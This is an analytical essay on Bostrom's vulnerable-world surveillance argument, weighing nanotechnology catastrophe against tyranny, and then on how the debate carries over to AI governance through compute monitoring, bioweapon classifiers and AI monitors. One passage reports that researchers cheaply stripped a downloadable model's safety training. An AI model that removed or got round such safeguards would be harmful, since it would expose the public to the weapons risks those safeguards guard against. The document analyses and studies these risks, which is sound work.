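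The study compares counties with heavier and lighter spying, because every county had some. It also concerns a dictatorship that used what it learned to keep critics out of universities and punish their families, which an honest system would not do. A tag might do less damage to friendships, because people would not have to wonder which friend was the informer. But it would pick up everything people said, while informers heard only a small part. The results are a serious warning about Bostrom's hope for greater trust, but they do not show how much harm universal monitoring would do.

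### Searching everyone to find a suspect

In many legal systems, the police need a reason to suspect a particular person or place before they search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe the place to be searched and the things officers are looking for. The amendment was a response to the general warrants that had let British officials search almost anyone. The High-tech Panopticon would instead search everyone to find out whom to suspect.

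Baltimore tried a much weaker form of pervasive surveillance in 2020. Aircraft filmed about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and a contractor kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to seven, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment by using these records without a warrant. Filming people inside their bedrooms would surely require a warrant too.

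Later cases have tested how far this protection goes. With a "geofence" warrant, police ask a company to search its users' location records for every phone that was near a crime. One appeals court held in 2024 that these are unconstitutional general warrants. In 2025, another appeals court allowed evidence from a geofence warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review that case.

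American courts allow some searches without individual suspicion, for example at airports and at roadblocks for drunk drivers. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks meant to find drugs, but added that the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitably limited one to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A defender of the tag could cite that remark, but a roadblock affects one road for a short time. People can also avoid airport searches by not flying, while nobody could opt out of the tag.

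European law is more explicit about emergencies. In a 2020 case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments may not, as a rule, require telecom companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. It made an exception for a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Even then, the order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

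France has since shown that a time limit may not keep data retention temporary. In 2021 its government cited a serious and current threat and ordered companies to keep such data for a year, then issued new orders in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The court also relaxed a related rule in 2024, letting France use retained internet addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement, provided that companies stored the data in a way that did not expose users' private lives.

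### If cities were being destroyed

Rights have always depended partly on the level of danger, and defenders of the proposal can reply that all these harms are small compared with the loss of a city. Bostrom thinks that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Attacks would also destroy liberty, because survivors would abandon the cities and probably live under curfews, with soldiers searching their homes.

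The strength of this argument depends on the number of attacks. If terrorists destroyed one city of a million people every year, they would kill about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Road accidents kill slightly more, and governments respond with driving licences, speed limits and breath tests. Losing a city would damage economies and governments far more than the same number of scattered deaths, but the comparison shows that even a terrible annual toll does not justify every measure. If terrorists destroyed 80 cities of that size each year, everyone would face a 1 per cent annual risk of being killed, or about 40 per cent over 50 years. Most people would then accept the tag if it worked, and it would be hard to argue that they were wrong.

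European courts often judge such measures by proportionality. They ask whether a measure would achieve its purpose, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In the extreme case, the benefit easily outweighs the harm, but that doesn't settle whether the tag would catch enough plotters or whether registering nanofactories would achieve nearly as much.

Public support would be strongest after such attacks, but Bostrom's argument about timing implies that the system should be built beforehand, when the public would have only a forecast as evidence. Officials might also refuse to publish their evidence, because explaining the danger could teach people how to cause it. Bostrom acknowledges that such secrecy may be necessary and that critics would say it makes a government dangerously unaccountable. Governments have been wrong about secret evidence of this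 kind before. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. At a minimum, outside experts would need full access to the evidence and the power to block the system.

Deciding when to stop would be harder still. Bostrom notes that if no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A year without attacks would not show whether monitoring was still needed, because it could mean that the monitoring had worked or that nobody had tried. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let police stop and search people without suspicion in areas that senior officers designated for up to 28 days at a time. The police designated all of Greater London and kept renewing the order for years. In 2009–10, police in Britain used the power about 100,000 times and made no arrests for terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, in a case brought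 by a protester and a journalist searched near an arms fair. A better rule would end the monitoring automatically unless legislators voted to continue it, and would set a condition for stopping in advance, such as a defence that had passed realistic trials.

### How the purpose spreads

Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only activities that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns. But he also hopes the system would save money on ordinary policing, and a government could get those savings only by using the tags against ordinary crime. The financial case for the system therefore depends on a wider use of the tags that his main argument does not justify.

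Counter-terrorism powers have often spread in this way:

- **Drug cases in the United States.** The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave police nationwide authority to search a home secretly and tell the occupant later. In 2013 they reported 11,129 requests to use or extend this power. Only 51 concerned terrorism, while more than 9,000 concerned drugs. The text had never limited the power to terrorism, although Congress passed it as part of an anti-terrorism law.
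- **School places in England.** In 2008 Poole council secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. It relied on a surveillance law that the government had promoted partly as protection against terrorism. A tribunal later ruled the operation unlawful.
- **Contact tracing in Israel.** In March 2020 the government told the Shin Bet security service to use its counter-terrorism phone tracking to find people who had been near coronavirus patients. The Supreme Court restricted the practice a year later.

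The Israeli case shows that good intentions offer little protection against new uses of surveillance, since the new use there was meant to save lives. If a tag recorded a murder or the abuse of a child, few politicians would defend a rule that made the police ignore it. They would then find it hard to exclude burglary, and then tax fraud.

AI would remove one practical limit on surveillance, the need for a person to watch each recording. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) predicts systems that could detect littering or jaywalking, link it to a person's official record and fine that person immediately. Most people break minor rules now and then, and tolerate those rules partly because nobody enforces them every time.

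Legislators could forbid courts to hear evidence from the tags in any case that did not involve weapons of mass destruction. That would help protect people from prosecution for other offences, but employers, immigration officials and tax inspectors can all harm someone without going to court. A limit built into the equipment would be harder to evade. A camera worn around the neck can be used to enforce a new rule after a software update, but a seal that reports only whether somebody has opened a nanofactory cannot be reprogrammed to detect other offences, such as jaywalking.

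## The risk that surveillance entrenches a tyranny

The worst new use of a surveillance system would be to keep a government in power against its people's wishes. Voters can remove officials who fine people for jaywalking, and the next government can repeal the rule, but a ruler who knew about every opposition meeting in advance might never face a serious challenge. Freitas thought this danger grave enough to justify tolerating some terrorism.

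### Terrorists and rebels

In his 2006 essay *What Price Freedom?*, Freitas argues that a system able to stop every terrorist could also stop every rebel. Both groups meet in secret, hide weapons and avoid the police, so equipment that reliably finds terrorists will also find rebels.

A system that spared rebels would need a way to recognise them. Freitas considers goals, methods and brain scans, and finds none reliable. People disagree about which goals are just, and the government under attack would decide. Rebels and terrorists also use some of the same methods. The French Resistance blew up railways and killed officials, and Nelson Mandela stayed on a US terrorism watch list until 2008, fourteen years after he became South Africa's president. A perfect brain scan might show that someone planned violence and sincerely believed in the cause, but that describes many fanatics as well as many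 liberators.

Freitas then points out that a tyrant would control better technology than a terrorist. A state would have more engineers, more nanofactories and the surveillance system itself. Past tyrants have also killed far more people than terrorists have. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Freitas concludes that people may have to accept some terrorism to keep resistance possible.

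The hardest case, he finds, is a resistance that could destroy humanity. A rebel group with a replicator able to consume the biosphere would endanger everyone, including the people it hoped to free. People who survive a tyranny may later regain their freedom, which extinction would make impossible. But they would have little hope of regaining it if the surveillance that stopped the rebels also made the tyranny permanent.

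A surveillance system too weak to stop terrorism could still prevent organised opposition to a government, so tolerating some terrorism might not keep resistance possible. If the system missed people at random, lone attackers would escape more easily than rebels, because a rebellion needs many people to escape detection at once. If it caught each conspirator half the time, independently of the others, a lone attacker would have an even chance of escaping, but a group of 20 would have about a one in a million chance of all escaping.

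The dilemma is milder if the system looks only for particular weapons. Most resistance movements do not need weapons of mass destruction, and many do better without any weapons. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 300 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Inspectors who could detect only unregistered nanofactories would not learn about a strike or a banned newspaper, whereas the High-tech Panopticon would record people planning either.

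Even the narrower system could give a ruler a great deal of power. In Phoenix and Treder's scheme, a central controller can switch off any licensed nanofactory. If people made their medicines and tools at home, a ruler who ran the controller could threaten to cut off anyone who joined a protest.

### Why coverage would have to be global

A country that watched only its own people would still be exposed to weapons made elsewhere, and a replicator could cross a border on its own. The Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats concludes that unless somebody can monitor and prevent such risks everywhere, there will always be places where a few people can "go rogue".

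Bostrom regards a state that refuses to watch its citizens as a danger to all the others, however well it governs itself. He says an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part. For his argument about vulnerability, he adds, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He notes that the argument does not require fully legitimate means, though he doesn't claim that such an outcome would be good overall.

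A plan to stop private attackers therefore requires overruling governments that refuse to join. If one of them had nuclear weapons, enforcing the plan could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent. Waiting for every government to agree might take decades, and Bostrom expects that by the time one reluctant country was ready to join, another might have changed its mind.

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) proposes international agencies as a less drastic option than a world government. They would inspect laboratories and monitor dangerous technologies, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He rejects Joy's idea of relinquishment because the same technologies could cure diseases and provide defences. He also thinks voluntary codes and national laws are too weak, because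 companies and states will put their own interests first.

Hughes draws on the discouraging history of arms control. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons, partly to protect its biotechnology companies' secrets. Hughes admits that inspectors can be deceived, and that work on nanotechnology could be done in very small buildings. He therefore wants global automated monitoring, including Freitas's satellites, and wants intelligence agencies to scan scientific publications for dangerous research.

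The biologist George Church proposed controls on DNA synthesisers that resemble a register of nanofactories. Every synthesiser would have an electronic locator, be programmed to refuse to synthesise dangerous pathogens, be sold only to approved laboratories and be registered with an international authority. An agency running such a register would know where the machines were, but it would not have recordings of everyone's conversations.

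Hughes also argues that monitoring depends on free societies. He thinks the main threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hidden inside closed regimes. In a democracy, trade unions and campaigners can report a suspicious laboratory or an unusual pattern of disease, which citizens of a dictatorship cannot safely do. If he is right, a surveillance system that became tyrannical would lose some of its best sources of information about the danger it was built to prevent. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan's chapter in that book makes a similar claim, that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways they are better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously.

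### A single point of failure

The economist Robin Hanson warns that a world government could become a single point of failure. If one country goes disastrously wrong today, others survive and can help it recover. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his argument, a world government that destroyed itself could quickly destroy civilization too.

Hanson compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month. To live 83 years, that person has to get through about a thousand months without acting on a suicidal mood. A world government would have to avoid a fatal mistake for much longer. If the chance of such a mistake were only 1 in 1,000 each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without making one. Governments are less impulsive than people, since many officials usually have to agree and elections can reverse a bad decision,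 but those protections would be among the first things a tyrant removed.

The Foresight Institute paper adds that great power attracts people who want to abuse it, so the fiercest competition would be for the most powerful office in the world. Even honest leaders could give in to blackmail. Countries that feared a takeover might also attack before the new government was established.

People have often escaped tyranny by leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a global state would remove this option and, in the worst case, might leave no escape at all. Bostrom accepts the danger. He writes that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that showed a better way.

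However, a world government might prevent disasters that separate states cannot. The essay *Singleton* predicts that it would reduce the risk of nuclear war and allow a single response to pandemics. But the essay makes an exception for a stable tyranny supported by mass surveillance, which it classifies as an existential risk in itself.

In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson complains that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. He also doubts that technology has been making small groups more destructive, because he has never seen data showing such a trend. The futurist Anders Sandberg, whom the post quotes, looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are roughly equal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.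 These figures are a good reason to doubt that small groups have already become much more dangerous, but they are little evidence about nanofactories, which do not exist yet and would remove much of the need for a support team.

### Whether surveillance keeps regimes in power

The best evidence on this risk comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. One contract, for a city police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

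When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so the economists also used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city can affect whether people there join in. The police don't control the weather, so if they buy more equipment after unrest that the weather helped to produce, the unrest is probably the reason. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

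The researchers then tested whether the equipment reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect in places where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect. This is evidence that the police systems made the difference, rather than the places being richer or more modern.

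Police forces that bought more facial recognition technology later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, the companies that supplied the technology were producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression in one country may therefore help pay for surveillance technology that governments elsewhere can buy.

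The study measures local unrest, not regime survival, and many local protests do not threaten the national government. Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

A broader but less reliable comparison also suggests that surveillance helps dictatorships survive. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported in 2020 that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had on average used more digital repression than those that collapsed. However, rich, well-organised dictatorships can afford more surveillance and might have survived without it.

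East Germany shows that even very thorough surveillance can fail to save a regime. The Stasi had an enormous network of informers, and the government knew a great deal about its opponents. But it could no longer rely on Soviet troops, and thousands of its citizens had left through Hungary in the summer of 1989. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Officials hesitated to order a massacre, and the security forces did not fire on the marchers. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

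A global High-tech Panopticon would remove several of these weaknesses. People could not escape through another country, as East Germans did through Hungary, and the regime would not depend on a foreign protector. The Foresight Institute's authors also worry about machines replacing police and soldiers. People sometimes refuse criminal orders, especially since the Nuremberg trials established that obedience is no excuse, but a robot will not refuse unless its designers make it able to. They expect governments to deploy such machines before anyone knows how to build in that ability. The decline in police hiring in China is a small step in this direction, because it leaves fewer people who could refuse.

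Caplan's history in *The totalitarian threat* suggests that rulers who feel secure have no less reason to be cruel. He argues that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary for keeping power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Rulers who can identify their opponents also have less need to keep everybody else content. The political scientist Xu Xu found in 2021 that as Chinese local governments acquired digital surveillance, they arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services.

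### Leaving the system switched off

Bostrom's idea of building the system in advance and keeping most of it on standby risks turnkey totalitarianism. He illustrates this with a passage by the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. Even after the police had obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would still be there if power passed to people acting out of "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgement.

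Paper records have already helped a tyranny find its victims. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept careful population registers for ordinary administration, and these recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. The Nazis and their collaborators killed about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the registers made it much harder for Dutch Jews to hide.

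People who seize a government usually also get its equipment. Bostrom mentions in a note about nuclear weapons that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup collapsed within days, but its leaders might have lasted longer if they could also have seen and heard everyone organising against them.

The risk of tyranny also grows the longer the system is in place. Suppose, for illustration, that a country changes its government every four years and each new government has a 1 per cent chance of using the system to take full control. Over a century, the chance that at least one of the 25 governments does so is about 22 per cent. Danger from nanofactories may be many decades away, so a system built now could be open to this abuse for decades before there was any such danger to guard against.

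Keeping the system on standby also conflicts with the safeguards meant to make it trustworthy. Bostrom wants several independent parties to consent before it operates, but he also thinks there might be only hours or days of warning. Requiring more people to agree raises the chance that one of them will delay it too long, while letting a single official start it would also let that official abuse it. Engineers could not leave the system completely off either, because they would have to test it on real people to discover its false-positive rate.

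Nanofactories would weaken the case for building the system early. If they worked as Drexler expects, a government could make billions of tags within days from designs it had already prepared, though a would-be tyrant could do the same. The government would still need trained staff, tested software and legal authority, but it would not need to put a camera in every home decades in advance.

### Building in calm or in crisis

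Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned project might reduce the overall risk even if it carried a serious risk of tyranny. A careful system begun in a calm period could remove the need to rush out a worse one after an attack, when frightened voters might accept almost anything.

Whether a careful surveillance project would lower the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a crisis is to prompt a crash programme. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance of this happening during the next century, and a 30 per cent chance that such a programme would end in tyranny. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 6 per cent. A careful project would lower that risk only if it replaced the crash programme and its own chance of ending in tyranny were below 6 per cent.

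The history of ThinThread gives some reason to doubt that privacy safeguards designed in a calm period would survive an emergency. Work done on it before the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the emergency programme that followed a head start, but that programme reportedly dropped the safeguards.

Bostrom is right that an emergency is a bad time to design a surveillance system, but a country could write the rules in advance without installing the cameras. Legislators could decide what an emergency system may look for, who has to approve it and when it must end. A frightened government might ignore those rules, but at least it would not already have a working system.

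### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Bostrom's view that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting can be written as an inequality. Surveillance is worth having only if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × loss from tyranny

Even this is only a minimum, because constant monitoring would harm people's everyday lives whether or not it led to tyranny.

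An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the two risks. Suppose that over the next century surveillance would cut the chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but raise the chance of a worldwide tyranny from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. The first risk would fall by 6 percentage points and the second would rise by 3.

The catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, who lose 40 years of life each, or 48 billion years in total. If living under the tyranny for a year is as bad as losing a quarter of a year of life, then each year of tyranny over 8 billion people is as bad as losing 2 billion years of life.

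| Length of the tyranny | Expected gain from surveillance (billions of years of life) | Expected loss (billions of years of life) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.9 | 1.2 | Worth it |
| 48 years | 2.9 | 2.9 | Equal |
| 100 years | 2.9 | 6.0 | Not worth it |
| 1,000 years | 2.9 | 60 | Not worth it |

The result depends mainly on how long the tyranny would last. Even if surveillance prevented every catastrophe, it could lower the risk of catastrophe by no more than 10 percentage points, which would raise the break-even length of the tyranny only from 48 years to 80. A tyranny could plausibly last anywhere from a few years to thousands of years. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, even though it had rivals abroad and no AI.

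Past totalitarian regimes fell to outside forces, resistance at home or a gradual change in values, according to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*. Global surveillance would eliminate the threat from outside forces and weaken resistance at home. Values might still change, particularly when an old ruler died and a successor wanted something different, but nobody knows how often that would be enough to end the tyranny.

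The severity of the catastrophe matters just as much if it could mean extinction. If only people now alive counted, extinction would take away 320 billion years of life, and surveillance would be worth it unless the tyranny lasted more than 320 years. If future generations count as well, even a permanent tyranny would take away the equivalent of only a quarter of the life that extinction would. A fall of 6 points in the chance of extinction would then justify a rise of up to 24 points in the chance of permanent tyranny. This illustrates Freitas's hardest case with numbers. Somebody who thought life under the tyranny was worse than no life at all would reach the opposite conclusion.

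In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He concludes that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes may be helping to bring about something worse.

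Caplan admits that these are guesses, and they cover a much longer period than the example. But if the difference in risk between many countries and one is anything like as large as he thinks, the need for global coverage is the most dangerous feature of the whole proposal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also takes the threat seriously, though it considers such a regime less likely than some other global catastrophes.

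The example also assumes that surveillance would make catastrophe less likely, which the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes. It observes that states, not terrorists, have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state would need powerful weapons to keep its position, and Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break away. The essay argues that such a state would look for further dangerous technologies while suppressing inventions that could threaten its power, including some that might have protected people.

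For nanotechnology this is quite plausible, since the government enforcing the ban would probably be the main owner of unrestricted nanofactories. But the essay assumes that a monitoring state would be about as ruthless as possible and would have to crush dissent to survive. Some governments have held dangerous weapons for decades while allowing elections and opposition parties. The essay also assumes that protective technologies are likely to arrive in time, which is no safer an assumption than Bostrom's pessimism. Its author accepts that modest international policing of nuclear weapons has helped, and might work for other technologies.

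Umbrello and Baum had good reason to call the net effect of molecular manufacturing through surveillance ambiguous, because it depends on the same unknown quantities as the inequality. Nobody can know the net effect of the High-tech Panopticon without knowing how long a future tyranny would last.

The case for a narrower system depends less on that guess. Suppose an international register of nanofactories gave half the protection in the example, reducing the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, but raised the chance of tyranny by only 0.1 points because it recorded machines and not conversations. It would be worth having unless the tyranny lasted more than 720 years, compared with 48 years for the full system.

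## How the argument passed into AI governance

Artificial intelligence affects the old argument in two ways. A capable model might help one person cause mass deaths, as a nanofactory might. It could also do the monitoring that a surveillance state would otherwise have to employ millions of people to do.

### The same fear about a different machine

The most direct link between the two debates is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI. He quotes Joy's warning from 2000 that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. He thinks AI could make this true, above all for biological weapons.

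Amodei argues that an attack takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur together. Someone who could make a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. An AI model that coached an angry loner through each step, over weeks or months, would supply the missing ability. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is also harmless only while its members lack the means, and Freitas had the same worry about beginners releasing viruses written by experts.

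Some of the people are the same too. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the mailing-list discussion of Freitas's paper in 2000, the same year he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Paul Christiano, who proposed surveilling things instead of people, later led AI safety work at a US government institute.

The comparison fails on materials, because a nanofactory would make the weapon itself, while an AI model only provides advice and its user still needs DNA, equipment and some practical skill. Someone outside the AI could therefore still stop an attack, for example by refusing an order for DNA, but these safeguards are currently weak. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. US federal law does not require these companies to screen their orders.

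By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. The effect on the overall risk of an attack depends on how many people try. If 80 people each attempted an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 8 per cent. Tripling each person's chance would raise that to about 21 per cent.

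Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent loners would have the patience for a project that takes months and might infect them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and organised terrorists have been patient. Still, the objection is reason to expect far fewer attempts than Bostrom's figure of one person in a million would imply.

### Surveillance as a condition of open access

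In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask whether surveillance could prevent harm in a world where almost everyone can use advanced AI. They point out that some users would be terrorists willing to die, so threats of retaliation would not stop them, and defenders would have to block each kind of weapon. Bostrom arrived at preventive policing by much the same reasoning.

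One AI governance paper lists surveillance among about 400 research questions but does not recommend it. Its preferred course is for governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use it.

To protect privacy, they suggest using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. They don't describe a design, but in principle the AI would examine a recording and report either an alarm or nothing. The operators would then erase its memory of the recording, which they couldn't do with a human guard. The method would also need far less computing than searching encrypted video.

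As with encrypted monitoring, the public would have to trust the operators not to keep a second copy or change what the AI listened for.

Erasing the monitor's memory would also make it less effective. Someone planning an attack might buy laboratory equipment in March and ask about doses in June, and each act might look innocent by itself. The monitor could not connect the two if its operators erased its memory every night, but keeping that memory for a year would mean storing a year of everybody's private life.

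### Chips, customers, users and everyone

Barnett and Scher also mention a narrower option, monitoring DNA synthesis, which they think could reduce some biological risks with little downside. Most current proposals for AI are similarly narrow.

| Target | What the watchers observe | Who watches | Position in 2026 | Private life exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | Location and owner of chips, electricity use, size of training runs | Chip companies, export officials, perhaps foreign inspectors | Export controls in force; wider registers and treaty inspections proposed | Very little |
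| Cloud customers | Identity, payments, amount of computing rented, sometimes the type of work | Cloud companies, which might report to governments | Companies check some customers; wider reporting rules proposed | Moderate, mostly business and research secrets |
| Model users | Questions and answers | AI companies, mainly through software | Some companies do it voluntarily | High, including health, work and beliefs |
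| The whole population | Speech, movements, purchases, messages | Governments | Governments buy some commercial records; nobody runs a complete system | Nearly everything |

How much a cloud company learns depends on what it measures. A meter might show that a customer used 20,000 chips for three months, which reveals little except that the customer was probably training a large model. A log of the programs a drug company ran could reveal its research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that methods for classifying customers' work, such as logs built into the hardware, collect information about what people do with their computers. It repeats a warning from the researchers Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties.

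Customers can also avoid domestic rules by using data centres abroad. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that analyse policy, includes the example of a rule that requires domestic computing companies to report large training runs. Raising the penalties would be a weak fix, because offshore data centres would still be exempt. The better fixes it lists include identity checks on customers, monitoring of chip supplies and reporting agreements with other countries. Bostrom's plan has the same gap, but the gap in the reporting rule is easier to close because few countries have data centres big enough for the largest runs.

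Some companies already routinely monitor the people who use their models. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has run a classifier, separate software that looks for and blocks answers about biological weapons. Amodei puts its cost at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Some competitors have no such software, and no law requires it, so he worries that companies will drop it to save money.

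A mistake by a classifier is much less serious than one by the High-tech Panopticon, because the user only loses an answer. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early version of their classifier refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. At that rate, 100 million requests a day would produce 380,000 mistaken refusals a day. People can tolerate that many refusals, but not that many police visits. The distinction is already becoming less clear, however, as OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police if they seemed about to seriously harm someone else.

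### Why a training run is easier to see than a nanofactory

Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 American homes. That is about 12,000 times the heat output of a nanofactory making ten kilograms of drones in a day. The data centre also needs a large building, cooling equipment and a grid connection. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Inspectors therefore have a scarce ingredient to count, as they do with plutonium. Drexler thought they would have no such ingredient to count with nanotechnology.

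This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a run on 100,000 chips, and inspectors can find any site with more than 1,000. If the trend continued, a run too small for them to find could produce the same ability after about four and a half years, or sooner if chips also improved.

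Meanwhile, the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to *GPS-Bench*. Inspectors would therefore be able to monitor the newest abilities well but would gradually lose track of older ones that might still be dangerous. They would also need legal powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that developers will find ways around unenforced computing thresholds.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies three likely ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI: chips spread too widely, training becomes too efficient, or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return, so they should prepare early, at relatively small cost. Bostrom makes a similar argument for building surveillance in advance. Barnett's version is much easier to accept, because governments could not easily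 use a register of chips to record what people say at home.

The cost of running a model is separate from the cost of training it. A company trains a model once, but people may then run it billions of times. The research group Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on advanced science questions fell about fortyfold a year. These figures would be misleading as estimates of training costs.

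A server with eight advanced chips can run many large models and draws about 10 kilowatts, close to the output of the nanofactory that no satellite could find. Inspectors can therefore detect a large training run but have little chance of detecting someone using the trained model.

A developer can check what users ask a model only if it keeps the model on its own computers. In 2026 the best downloadable models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of one large downloadable model for less than $200. A dangerous model released for download would be like an unrestricted nanofactory, because anyone could copy it and nobody could recall it.

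Controls therefore have to work before a model is released. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory independent testing for models above a computing threshold. Testers would look for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would benefit from rules that hold back downloadable rivals. But the proposal puts the tests at the right time, when one organisation still controls the model.

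### Defence in place of surveillance

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different answer, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". Under d/acc, societies would speed up work on technologies that make attacks fail, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He argues that places that are easy to defend, like mountainous Switzerland, have tended to be freer because people there depend less on a powerful protector.

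Drexler's active shields came from the same hope, but Buterin's defences are ordinary products that many people can own. Buterin's defences also reveal little about anyone, since a lamp that kills germs in the air records nothing and a sewage sample tested for new viruses mixes the waste of thousands of households.

Defence against disease also has the advantage that it doesn't have to stop every attacker, whereas a monitoring system would have to catch almost every one of Bostrom's plotters. If each infected person would infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections. That is two thirds for a disease with an R of 3, and at least 92 per cent for one as contagious as measles, with an R of 12 or more. The same precautions work however many people attack.

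Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence because it would have to work against all weapons of mass destruction, and biological ones look much easier to make than to stop. Amodei also expects defence to be of limited help in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for millions. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invest enough.

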